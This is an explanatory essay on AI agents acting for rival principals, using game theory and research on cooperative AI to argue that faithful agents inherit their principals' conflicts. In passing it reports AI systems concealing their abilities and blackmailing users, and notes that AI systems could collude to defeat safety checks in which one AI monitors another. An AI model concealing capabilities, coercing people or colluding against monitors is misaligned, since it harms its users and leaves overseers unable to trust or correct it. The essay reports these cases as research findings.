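# AI agents that act for rival principals: why greater capability need not bring cooperation

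## What is an AI delegate, and what would it inherit?

An AI delegate, or agent, is an AI system that makes choices on behalf of a person, firm or state, called its principal. It may set a shop's prices, book a table for a diner or recommend a plan to a military commander. Economists have long studied the problem of getting a single agent, such as an employee or a broker, to act as its principal would wish. But delegates also deal with one another, and this creates a different problem because their principals may want incompatible things.

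A faithful delegate ranks the possible outcomes exactly as its principal does, and most buyers would presumably ask for that. In *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its online course, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. This is a plausible guess about demand, not a survey result. If it is right, delegates will inherit their principals' conflicts along with their preferences.

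### Two firms and two prices

Suppose two rival firms sell the same product, and each lets an AI agent set its price for the coming month. Each agent picks High or Low once, without seeing the other's choice. Each firm earns a profit of 10 if both agents pick High, and 5 if both pick Low. If only one agent picks Low, its firm draws most of the customers and earns 12, while the other earns 2.

| | Firm B's agent picks High | Firm B's agent picks Low |
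|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent picks High** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A's agent picks Low** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

The firms are the principals, and the numbers are their payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each firm. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Firm B's agent picks High, the best reply for Firm A's agent is Low, since 12 is more than 10. If Firm B's agent picks Low, the best reply is again Low, since 5 is more than 2. A dominant choice is one that is the best reply to everything the other side might do. Low is dominant for both agents, so both pick it.

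When both prices are Low, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price, because its payoff would fall from 5 to 2. A set of choices with this property is called a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in the price game, because a firm whose agent has picked High would always gain by switching to Low.

Yet if both firms moved from Low to High, each one's payoff would rise from 5 to 10. A change like this, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off, is called a Pareto improvement. Of the four outcomes in the table, only the one where both choose Low allows a Pareto improvement, and it is the outcome that two competent agents reach.

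Social scientists call this a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines one as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff from the uncooperative choice whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if none does. One of its examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when each resident does better by driving but all would do better if everyone cycled. In the price game, Low is the uncooperative choice. With two players, the dilemma becomes the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of four payoffs. A player gets the most from defecting alone (12 in the price game), followed by joint cooperation (10), joint defection (5) and cooperating alone (2).

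This argument requires only that each agent has its own firm's payoffs. Neither needs to know anything about the other, and an agent that could predict its rival's choice perfectly would still pick Low, whatever it predicted.

The argument assumes that the game has a single round. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The pair did not settle into steady defection. Nash, who commented on a draft of the results, pointed out that this was not evidence against defecting in a game that people play only once. When the game repeats, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Firms in real markets set prices repeatedly, so it does not follow from the table that their agents will end up at Low.

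Dawes also distinguished payoffs, which are external rewards such as money, from utilities, which are whatever moves a person to choose, including altruism, social norms and conscience. An owner who counts each unit of the rival's profit as half a unit of their own would rate both choosing High at 15 (10 plus half of 10) and undercutting a High rival at 13 (12 plus half of 2). Against a Low rival, the same owner would rate High at 8 and Low at 7.5. High is then the dominant choice, so the owner faces no dilemma. A faithful delegate would share the owner's concern for the rival, but one told only to maximise profit would act on the payoffs alone and undercut where the owner would have chosen High.

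Calling High prices "cooperation" also makes them sound better than they are. The two firms would gain at the expense of their customers, whom the table leaves out, so a Pareto improvement for the players may be a loss for everyone else. Cooperation between rivals at a third party's expense is collusion, which competition law exists in part to prevent.

### From a fixed sum to a shared goal

The price game mixes common and opposed interests. Both firms prefer both going High to both going Low, but each would like to be the only one to go Low. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such mixed-motive games in the broad middle of a range, with pure conflict at one end. If the two agents had to divide a fixed sum of 20 between their firms, for example, every unit more for one firm would be a unit less for the other. No division would be a Pareto improvement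 on any other, so the agents could not produce a joint gain by cooperating.

The opposite extreme is a game of pure common interest, in which anything that raises one player's payoff raises the other's. Agents can fail even in these games. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule for making way for an emergency vehicle, which is to pull to the right, and another on the Indian rule, which is to pull to the left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The two models had the same goal, and either rule would have achieved it if both had followed it. An agreed rule would have prevented the failure because neither model gained from it, but agreement is not enough in the price game, where each firm profits by breaking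 the rule.

Some mixed-motive situations are milder than the social dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses a textbook example in which two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they end up apart, each gets 0. If they meet at Bach, the friend who prefers Bach gets 2 and the other gets 1, and at Stravinsky the payoffs are reversed. Both meetings are Nash equilibria, so neither friend has any reason to break an agreement, but they disagree about which agreement to make. Two faithful delegates would inherit that disagreement.

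It is hard to say how much of life falls in this middle region. Dafoe and colleagues note that two players with two choices each, who rank the four outcomes from best to worst, can face 144 distinct games, and that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. That count doesn't show how often each game occurs in real life, where they say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare. AI research had nonetheless leaned towards pure conflict. Many of the field's most famous systems played games of this kind, such as chess, Go and poker, which give a system no chance to learn how to cooperate.

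### Control problems and cooperation problems

When several principals each act through an agent, two kinds of problem can arise. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates them with two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a scenic road. If a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the view, the passenger has a control problem, meaning that the agent fails to do what its own principal wants. If both cars take the same road and hold each other up, the passengers have a cooperation problem, which can happen even when each car is doing its best for its own passenger. Dafoe and colleagues call the first kind of problem "vertical" and the second "horizontal".

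The price game shows how the two problems differ. Suppose Firm A wants profit, but a fault in its agent's objective makes the agent always pick High. Firm B's agent has no such fault and picks Low, so Firm A earns 2 and Firm B earns 12. This is a control problem, and Firm A can solve it alone by repairing its agent. Both agents then pick Low and each firm earns 5. Firm A gains 3 and Firm B loses 7, so their combined earnings fall from 14 to 10. Each agent now does exactly what its firm would have done in its place, but the conflict between the firms remains.

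Rival principals bring this horizontal conflict to their delegates, and solving the control problem does not solve it. Sourbut and colleagues prove in a formal model that principals can still end up badly off even with perfect control of every agent. Dafoe and colleagues give the intuition. When a machine is successfully aligned with its user, the two have a pure common interest and can count as one player. That still leaves the other player, which has its own interests.

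Control still matters. A principal whose agent ignores instructions cannot keep a bargain with a rival, even one that both want. And no firm would accept a faulty agent to raise joint profits when the rival collects the gain. But all the principals can end up with a poor result even if each controls its own agent well.

### Where the question arose

Early research on AI safety mostly considered one person delegating to one machine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls this case "single/single delegation" and adds three others, with the number of humans always given before the number of AI systems. In "multi/multi delegation", several human stakeholders delegate to several AI systems. A stakeholder may be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. The paper leaves open when a firm or a state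 meets that condition.

Critch and Krueger looked beyond the case of one user and one system because they expected that it would not last. Once someone has a powerful system that does what one user wants, outsiders will want a share of control over it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers will also have an incentive to sell copies, and competing research groups will have an incentive to build their own. Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction, which matters far more than a month's profits, but the argument about incentives does not depend on how much is at stake.

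Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people could then manage their many delegates through ordinary diplomacy and law. As a reason for hope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which states signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cited a reason for doubt, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing investors together caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. A treaty that takes 14 years would help little with agents that react to one another before anybody can intervene. Critch and Krueger concluded that it would be wise to work on the technical problems in advance.

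Later in 2020 Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research field, Cooperative AI, centred on the horizontal problem. Researchers would take the parties' preferences as given and study how the parties can bargain, communicate credibly, trust one another and make binding promises. Work on aligning a machine with one user had given these questions relatively little attention.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents fail despite having the same goal, as with the two driving models. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where others do not want them to, as in markets. Conflict, as they define it, does not require fighting and covers any outcome of a mixed-motive situation on which a Pareto improvement was possible. A pair of Low prices is therefore a conflict if only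 the two firms' interests count. If the customers' interests count too, the failure is instead the pair of High prices, which is classed as collusion.

Hammond and colleagues also describe cases for each type of principal, some more hypothetical than others. In the hypothetical case for individual users, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user can decide later and cancel the rest. A person could do this by telephone today, but the effort and embarrassment usually prevent it. The assistant removes the effort and may not inherit the embarrassment. If every diner had such an assistant, the restaurants would fill with bookings that nobody meant to keep, and all the diners would be worse off. The case therefore meets both of Dawes's conditions.

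Some firms already delegate pricing to algorithms. From 2017, German petrol stations widely adopted software that adjusts prices in response to past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. In markets with two sellers, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%. The sellers moved towards High, the opposite of what the single-round game predicts, at drivers' expense.

States have so far used such systems mainly as advisers. The American company Palantir has built planning tools for armed forces around large language models, and in 2023 the US Department of Defense was evaluating models for similar work. These tools make recommendations but a commander decides, so the state has delegated less than the petrol station has. The recommendations still serve one side of a dispute, and the other side may have its own tool.

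## Why does handing a conflict to a faithful agent leave it in place?

When a principal hands a decision to a faithful agent, the best choice stays the same. To see why, let û be the payoff that an outcome gives the principal, and u the number that the agent assigns to that outcome. The two numbers can differ even if the preferences are the same, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. The agent shares its principal's preferences, including preferences between gambles, if u = a·û + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive.

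### The same best replies on a different scale

Suppose the rivals have made their choices and the agent is comparing two options, x and y. If the agent chooses x over y, the principal gains û(x) − û(y). On the agent's scale, the gain is (a·û(x) + b) − (a·û(y) + b) = a·(û(x) − û(y)). Since a is positive, the two gains have the same sign, so whichever option is better for the principal is also better for the agent.

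This is true whatever the rivals do, so the agent has the same best replies as its principal. A Nash equilibrium consists of best replies, so the agents also have the same equilibria as their principals. This still holds when players randomise, because average payoffs rescale in the same way as single ones.

To check this in the price game, let each agent's score u be three times its firm's profit û plus 7, so u = 3û + 7.

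| | Firm B's agent picks High | Firm B's agent picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent picks High** | A's agent scores 37, B's agent scores 37 | A's agent scores 13, B's agent scores 43 |
| **Firm A's agent picks Low** | A's agent scores 43, B's agent scores 13 | A's agent scores 22, B's agent scores 22 |

Undercutting a rival that picks High now adds 6 to the agent's score, where it added 2 to the firm's profit. Matching a rival that picks Low adds 9 instead of 3. Low is still dominant, and both agents would still do better if both picked High.

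An agent that ranks the outcomes correctly may still not be faithful enough. The concert example has a third equilibrium, in which both friends choose at random. The Stravinsky lover goes to Bach with probability 1/3, which leaves the Bach lover indifferent, since 2 × 1/3 equals 1 × 2/3. If the Bach lover's agent values meeting at Bach at 10 instead of 2, it ranks the outcomes as before, but it is indifferent only if the Stravinsky lover goes to Bach with probability 1/11, so the equilibrium changes.

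Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, showed that besides the rescaling, an agent's score can include an extra amount that depends only on the rivals' choices without changing the game's equilibria. Among rules that convert each payoff separately, outcome by outcome, no others preserve the equilibria of every game, though other rules may preserve those of a particular game.

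The extra amount can hide a large difference between an agent's preferences and its principal's. If each agent in the price game scores an extra 20 whenever its rival picks Low, both agents still pick Low, but each now scores 25 when both prices are Low and only 10 when both are High. The firms would rather both prices were High, but their agents would turn down an offer to switch. An agent can therefore behave exactly as its principal would in a single round without being faithful.

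### A model with two games

Sourbut and colleagues model delegation as a pair of games, with one agent for each principal. In the agent game, the agents choose actions and receive payoffs according to their own objectives. The principal game has the same actions, but its payoffs are what each combination of actions is worth to the principals, who do not act themselves. Four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1, separate what the agents prefer from how well they play.

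Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. To ignore differences of scale, the method shifts and rescales each set of payoffs to a standard form. The paper's worked example does this by subtracting the midpoint and dividing by half the range. Firm A's profits of 10, 2, 12 and 5 become 0.6, −1, 1 and −0.4, and so do its agent's scores of 37, 13, 43 and 22. The distance between them is zero, so the alignment is 1. Opposite preferences would give 0. The two self-driving cars in the paper score 1/3 and 5/6, because the first car reverses several of its passenger's preferences while the second comes close to matching them.

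Individual capability is an agent's skill at pursuing its own objective, given what everyone else is doing. The measure depends on where the agent's choice falls between its worst and best available replies. In the price game, an agent that picks High scores 0 because High is its worst reply, even when its rival also picks High and both firms earn 10.

Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the average payoff. It is 1 if all the agents have identical preferences and 0 if two agents divide a fixed sum. The price game scores about 0.11 under the formula that Sourbut and colleagues used in their simulations, so it is much closer to pure conflict than to common interest.

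Collective capability is the share of the loss from conflict that the agents manage to avoid. In the price game, the average profit is 5 in equilibrium and 10 at best. If two individually capable agents can secure an average of 8, they avoid 3 of the 5 lost to conflict and score 0.6.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any value of one measure is compatible with any values of the other three. A developer could therefore raise individual alignment from 0.5 to 1 without changing collective alignment.

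### How much the principals can lose

To compare losses across games, Sourbut and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the average payoff if every principal could have its favourite outcome and the average if each had its least favourite. In the price game these averages are 12 and 2, a difference of 10. The firms lose 5 by ending up at Low, which is half the difference.

The loss can be far greater. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 1 for defecting alone, 0.99 if both cooperate, 0.01 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting gains a player only 0.01, but it does so whatever the other player does, so two perfectly controlled agents both defect. Compared with cooperating, each player loses 98% of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs, and shrinking the 0.01 margin can bring that loss arbitrarily close to 100%. The paper's Lemma 2 therefore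 establishes that perfect control of each agent cannot guarantee any particular share of the available welfare, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

Such losses can occur even when the agents' interests are not strongly opposed. *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, by Conitzer, gives an example with two agents that each supply part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and the lower of the two sets the quality of the whole. Both agents care mainly about overall quality, but each has a slight incentive to choose the lower number. If both choose 100, each gets 111, but an agent that drops to 90 while the other stays at 100 gets 112. If both choose 90, each gets 101, and an agent that drops to 80 gets 102. An agent can keep gaining 1 by going one step below the other until both reach 0, where each gets 11. Sourbut and colleagues prove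 in Lemma 4 that, as the number of steps in a game like this grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the share of welfare lost also approaches 1.

Mistakes can reduce welfare as much as competent play can. Suppose two agents each choose green, amber or red. Green is the best reply to any choice, and if both agents choose it, each gets 100, the best possible result. An agent whose partner chooses amber gets 1 from green, 0.9 from amber and 0 from red. Competent agents therefore both choose green. But if both mistakenly choose amber, each gets 0.9 when it could have got 1 by choosing green. Each agent scores 0.9 for individual capability, yet together they lose more than 99% of the welfare they could have had. The paper's Lemma 5 generalises this by showing that, however small the errors, some game exists in which they turn the best possible result into almost the worst.

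All three lemmas prove that such games exist without showing how common they are. Sourbut and colleagues note that small errors do little harm in many games. In the price game, such errors can even raise joint profits, as they did when the faulty agent always picked High.

Theorem 1 brings the sources of loss together in one upper limit. With its symbols put into words, it has this form:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + exchange rate × (cost of errors + (1 − collective capability) × cost of conflict) + remainder

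The loss on the left is the gap between the principals' best possible average payoff and the one they get. Misalignment adds up the differences between each agent's preferences and its principal's, giving more weight to principals with more at stake. The cost of errors is the gap between the worst equilibrium and the worst result that slightly incompetent agents might reach. The cost of conflict is the gap between the best possible result and the worst equilibrium, and agents with more collective capability avoid more of it. Both costs are measured on the agents' scale, so the exchange rate converts them to the principals' scale.

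When the agents in the price game are faithful and competent, misalignment and the cost of errors are both zero. If the agents score u = 3û + 7, the cost of conflict is 37 − 22 = 15, and the exchange rate is 1/3. With no collective capability, the limit is 15 × 1/3 = 5, which is exactly what each firm loses. More control cannot reduce this figure because it affects only the two terms that are already zero.

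Faithful agents that cooperate perfectly can still serve their principals poorly if they score profits on different scales. Suppose Firm A's agent scores ten times Firm A's profit, while Firm B's agent scores Firm B's profit. If the agents cooperate by maximising the sum of their scores, they will choose Low for Firm A and High for Firm B, since 120 + 2 is more than 100 + 10. Firm A earns 12 and Firm B earns 2, for a total of 14, although they could have earned 10 each. Neither firm could earn more without the other earning less, but the outcome is a poor bargain for Firm B. The scale of an agent's scores is irrelevant when agents compete, but it matters once they add their scores together. Sourbut and colleagues found the same effect in 100,000 simulated games. With uneven scales, principals could lose welfare even when their agents were perfectly aligned with them and maximised the agents'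 combined score.

In their main simulations, Sourbut and colleagues varied each of the four measures from 0 to 1 while holding the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games, each with about ten outcomes, and averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes that fitted the agents' capability scores. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern persisted in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set anywhere from 0 to 1, although the theorem's limit became less precise in larger games.

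These results are a check on the mathematics more than evidence about AI systems. The agents were sets of random numbers rather than trained models, and randomly drawn payoffs need not resemble those of a market or a treaty. The capability scores also determined which outcomes entered the average, so a rise in welfare with capability was to be expected. Applying the measures to real agents would be harder. In tests on 100 random games, capability was much harder to estimate than alignment, because it depends on what the agents could have achieved as well as what they did achieve, and an observer may never see the alternatives.

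### What has to stay the same

The invariance argument holds only if the agent has the same actions available as its principal. A difference in speed alone can violate this condition. A manager who sets one price a month cannot respond to a rival's cut until the next month, but an agent that resets the price every hour can respond almost at once. The agents are then playing a game with many rounds, even if their principals were not.

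The agent must also have the same information as its principal, although this matters more in some games than in others. A delegate that could see where the other friend was going would follow, so the two would never end up at different concerts. Knowing the rival's price in advance would not matter in the price game, because Low is dominant.

Delegation can also remove the effort that had discouraged a conflict. Suppose cutting a price takes a manager effort worth 2.5. Undercutting a High rival now yields 9.5, less than the 10 from staying High, so both High is an equilibrium. Against a Low rival, Low yields 2.5 and High yields 2, so both Low is an equilibrium too. Two managers who trust each other to stay High have no reason to cut their prices. If each delegates to software that cuts prices without effort, undercutting is worth 12 again and both Low is the only equilibrium. Both agents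 are faithful, yet delegation has created a dilemma that the managers did not have. The restaurant assistants that book every table in town do harm in the same way.

A further condition is that the agent really has its principal's objective. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this: people find it hard to communicate their goals fully, and an AI system acquires goals from several sources, some of which contradict one another. Systems have pursued other goals against their users' interests, by concealing what they could do or, in extreme cases, by blackmail. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people also routinely delegate, for instance in medicine, to agents whose values differ from theirs, because the agent's greater competence makes up for the difference. Its proofs require near-perfect alignment only for an agent that a principal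 would trust with any decision.

A perfectly faithful agent is therefore an idealisation, but the conclusion often holds when an agent falls slightly short of it. In the price game, Low beats High by at least 2. An agent that misjudged each of its firm's payoffs by up to 0.9 would shift the comparison by at most 1.8, so it would still pick Low. In a game with a smaller margin, such as the dilemma where defecting gains only 0.01, a tiny distortion could reverse the choice.

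Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that no rival can inspect the agent before acting. If Firm B can read the instructions of Firm A's agent, Firm A can use those instructions to influence what Firm B does. Firm A might then gain by giving its agent an objective that differs from its own, or by binding the agent to a promise. Sourbut and colleagues set aside how principals respond to one another's choice of agent.

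### Would agents that can bind themselves be in a dilemma at all?

One might object that the price game misdescribes capable agents. If the two agents can sign an enforceable contract that makes each pay a penalty of 4 for picking Low, undercutting a High rival yields 8 instead of 12, and matching a Low rival yields 1 instead of 5. High is then dominant. On this objection, agents that can sign such a contract were never in a true prisoner's dilemma, so a proof about prisoner's dilemmas does not apply to them.

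Sourbut and colleagues accept part of this. If you write every means of cooperation into the game itself, then in a true prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to do but defect, and agents with better cooperative abilities would have been playing a different game. They don't build their measures this way because it would blur two reasons agents might do well together. The agents might want the same outcome, or they might want different outcomes and have a way to overcome the difference. To tell these cases apart, Sourbut and colleagues keep the original payoffs fixed and score collective capability separately.

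The score for collective capability is based on how much welfare the agents obtain, by whatever means, so it cannot be used to predict whether they will find a means. It can also conflict with the score for individual capability. Two agents that reach joint High through a contract have cooperated perfectly, but High is never a best reply in the original table, so each would score 0 for individual capability on those payoffs.

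The objection does not refute the invariance argument, because the ability to make contracts does not come from being faithful. If the firms could have signed the contract themselves, they had no dilemma to hand over, and faithful agents will sign it as their firms would have. If only the agents can sign it, they have an action that their principals lacked, so the argument's condition that the available actions stay the same is not met.

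### Conflicts that principals would and would not endorse

Faithful agents may pass on a conflict that their principals would defend, but AI systems might also start one that nobody wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last of three posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, centers on this distinction. The posts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. In them, an AI system is "intent-aligned" if it tries to do what its overseers want. A conflict is "unendorsed" if it arises from decisions that none of the human principals would have approved, on reflection, when they deployed their systems.

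Endorsing a conflict means endorsing the decisions that led to it, which people can do while regretting the result. The owner of Firm A would be sorry to earn 5 when 10 was possible, but on reflection would still approve of the agent's choice of Low, because choosing High against a Low rival would have earned only 2. The price war is a costly conflict as the Center on Long-Term Risk defines it, since both agents would prefer another outcome, but it is arguably endorsed. It would not be endorsed if the agents had overlooked a lawful and binding agreement that was open to them.

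Intent-aligned systems will enter a conflict that no principal would endorse only if two things go wrong. They must lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their overseers want from it, and they must fail to check with those overseers in time. For example, two governments might have agents negotiate over a border. Each agent knows that its government wants the territory but underestimates how much it fears a war, so both hold out too long. Either agent might prevent the war by asking its government how much it wants to avoid one.

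Such a question might come too late, because an agent may already have committed itself irrevocably to a demand, or a catastrophe may have left its overseers unable to intervene. Asking may also fail if the AI's earlier advice has distorted what the overseers think they want. The posts present these as possibilities worth investigating and give no probabilities. They also acknowledge that "endorsed after reflection" is a vague standard.

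Some unendorsed conflicts are actually control problems. If developers repeatedly keep whichever system outscores its rivals, they may select for spite, a preference for harming the other side. An agent in the price game that cared only about its firm's profit minus the rival's would score 0 whether both prices were High or both were Low. It would therefore gain nothing from a joint move to High, even though that move would double its owner's profit. Better alignment would correct this fault.

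The distinction affects who can solve the problem. When governments knowingly order their systems to fight, the remedy has to address the governments' motives or incentives. Engineers can do more about unendorsed conflict, though that work may be able to wait, since well-aligned AI assistants might one day do the necessary research much faster than people can. The Center on Long-Term Risk posts grant that researchers should give low priority to questions that can wait for such help. They give higher priority to preventing aligned systems from locking in disastrous bargaining positions, because later research might come too late to undo them.

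## Would more capable agents find a way to cooperate anyway?

Conflict wastes resources. Each firm in the price game gives up 5 by ending at Low, and a war destroys things either side could have used. Very capable agents should notice such losses, and each would gain by avoiding its share. So one might expect them to find a better outcome and a way to secure it, even if their principals want incompatible things.

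Allan Dafoe, who helped to propose the field of Cooperative AI, called a strong version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he credited the case for it to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers who write about advanced AI. As Dafoe described their view, cooperation between AGIs is very important but will come as a by-product of general ability, so it may not need separate investment.

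Advanced AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot, so this optimism doesn't depend on goodwill. Dafoe found Shulman's proposal the most compelling. Two rival systems would jointly build a third, each checking that it had no hidden bias towards the other, and would then give it the power to decide between them. Dafoe also cited the game theorist Robert Powell, who argued that every cooperation problem is fundamentally a commitment problem, because parties that could bind themselves to a judge's ruling would have no cooperation problem left. If Powell is right, solving the technical problem of commitment could by itself prevent most conflicts that would harm both sides. The more harm a conflict would do, the more both sides would gain from solving that problem.

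The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people have failed to solve the commitment problem throughout history, so relying on a solution is hardly a plan. Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on one, but he thought AI might take us much further towards it than we realise.

### Two ways the hypothesis could fail

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second of the three Center on Long-Term Risk posts, Clifton examines two ways capable agents might still fight. Conflict may not be costly to the agents themselves, or they may become able to fight before they are able to settle.

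A purely spiteful agent would not prefer peace to conflict, so conflict is no loss to it. An unforgiving agent would not prefer peace either if it would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement but its favourite. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder spite or unforgivingness also makes conflict more likely because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

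Suppose two evenly matched states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus 20), so both would accept any division that gives each side at least 30. But suppose one state cares as much about its rival losing a unit as about gaining one itself. War leaves the two states equally well off on average, so this state will accept no less than 50. The range of shares it could receive in a peaceful deal shrinks from 30–70 to 50–70. If both states are equally spiteful, they will accept only an equal split, and a small misjudgement by either could start a war.

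The other possibility is that early AGIs could start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee their own future disputes. They would then be little better than people at making credible promises. Even agents that could build more transparent successors might hesitate, because the work takes time and a rival could use that time to get ahead. Clifton adds that a very complex system's willingness to fight may depend on too many things to summarise, in which case a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. He does not estimate how likely any of this is.

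Developers may have some influence over which abilities AI gains first. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that some safety researchers would prefer AI to excel at science while remaining socially and strategically simple, because people could manage such systems more easily. He said Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued for this. Dafoe himself favours developing cooperative skill early, because he expects rapid technical change to cause disruption that people will need help managing.

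He also acknowledged that AI systems could become too good at cooperating. If they can bargain much faster than people, they may leave people out. Several safety techniques rely on one AI system to check another and would fail if the systems colluded. So even if the hypothesis is true, it may do little to reassure the principals.

### What skill removes and what it leaves

"Capability" covers several abilities, and they affect different losses.

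| Source of loss | Example | Effect of greater skill |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | An agent misjudges which price earns more | Removes the loss, if the error was doing harm |
| Slow communication | An offer expires before the reply arrives | Removes the loss |
| Missed trades | A buyer who would pay 100 never finds a seller who would take 80 | Removes the loss |
| A dominant incentive to defect | The price game | Leaves the loss |
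| Division of a fixed sum | Buyer and seller divide the gain of 20 from their trade | May change who gets more, but cannot enlarge the sum |
| Inability to commit | A state attacks a rival that will soon be stronger | Removes the loss only if the agents can bind themselves |
| Private information | Neither side knows how strong the other is | Removes the loss only if the agents can prove the facts and want to |

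A better search agent creates new value when it brings the buyer and seller together. A better bargaining agent can then win its principal 15 of the 20 instead of 10, but only by leaving the other side with 5. The same model may have both skills, so an overall capability score would not measure how much of its benefit comes at someone else's expense.

The commitment problem can prevent cooperation even between agents that understand each other perfectly. Clifton gives the example of two countries that claim the same indivisible holy site. A lottery would be fairer and less destructive than a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so. Likewise, if a country whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, it may be rational for its weaker neighbour to attack now.

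Private information causes a different problem. Suppose a war over a prize of 100 would cost each side 10, and State A does not know whether State B is weak or strong. A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. A weak B therefore expects 10 from war and a strong B expects 50, and each would accept a settlement worth that much. A can demand 50, which either type will accept, or 90, which only a weak B will accept. If the two types are equally likely, demanding 90 gives A an average of 60, because half the time A gets 90 and half the time it fights a strong B and expects 30. A should therefore demand 90, even though half the time this leads to a war when a split of 45 for A and 55 for B would have left both sides better off.

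Neither state has made a mistake. A strong B could prevent the war by proving its strength, but the proof might expose a secret weapon or a weakness. Clifton suggests conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals the facts only once the other has bound itself not to misuse them, but that again requires a way to commit.

But the ability to commit also creates dangers. If two agents each bind themselves to accept no less than 60 out of 100, without knowing what the other will do, no division can satisfy both. Agents could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash. Perfect commitment could solve the problem of costly conflict, but Clifton warns that small improvements in commitment might increase the losses, because an agent that can make its threats more credible may make and carry out more of them.

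### When better reasoning ends cooperation

Skill can also undo cooperation that already exists. Suppose the two agents play the price game for exactly 100 months, and both know this. Each starts at High and stays there unless its rival picks Low, after which it picks Low for good. If neither undercuts, each firm earns 1,000. But an agent that undercuts only in month 100 earns its firm 1,002, because its rival has no month left in which to retaliate.

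Both agents should therefore pick Low in month 100, whatever has happened before. An agent that foresees this has no future cooperation to protect in month 99, so it should pick Low then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier month, back to month 1. Two perfect reasoners pick Low every month and earn 500 each.

Agents with less memory can do better. Game theorists often model a limited player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, each of which determines its next move. The retaliating strategy needs only two states, one for High and one for Low. Undercutting only in month 100 needs 100 states, because against a rival that always picks High, the machine can only tell the months apart by using a separate state for each. A machine with 99 states can wait no later than month 99 to undercut. It would then earn 980 from the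 first 98 months, 12 from the next and 5 from the last, a total of 997, which is less than the 1,000 it would earn by always picking High. So if neither agent has more than 99 states, permanent High prices are an equilibrium.

Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact statement. The result holds for any positive whole number k, provided the number of rounds, T, is large enough. If each player's number of states is between the kth root of T and T to the power k, some equilibrium gives an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation, though the players may need to randomise to achieve it. When k is 2 and T is 10,000, for example, the range runs from 100 states to 100 million, so many of the players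 it covers have more than enough states to count the rounds. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) later obtained this result as a special case of a broader one.

Cooperation disappears again if the players become powerful enough. Neyman shows that if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection in every round.

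The theorem does not imply that limited agents will cooperate, since defecting in every round remains an equilibrium for them too. The result also depends on the players knowing when the game will end. Rival shops rarely know which month will be their last, so they cannot use backward induction. The result is more relevant to agents that work under a fixed-term contract or compete in a set number of auctions.

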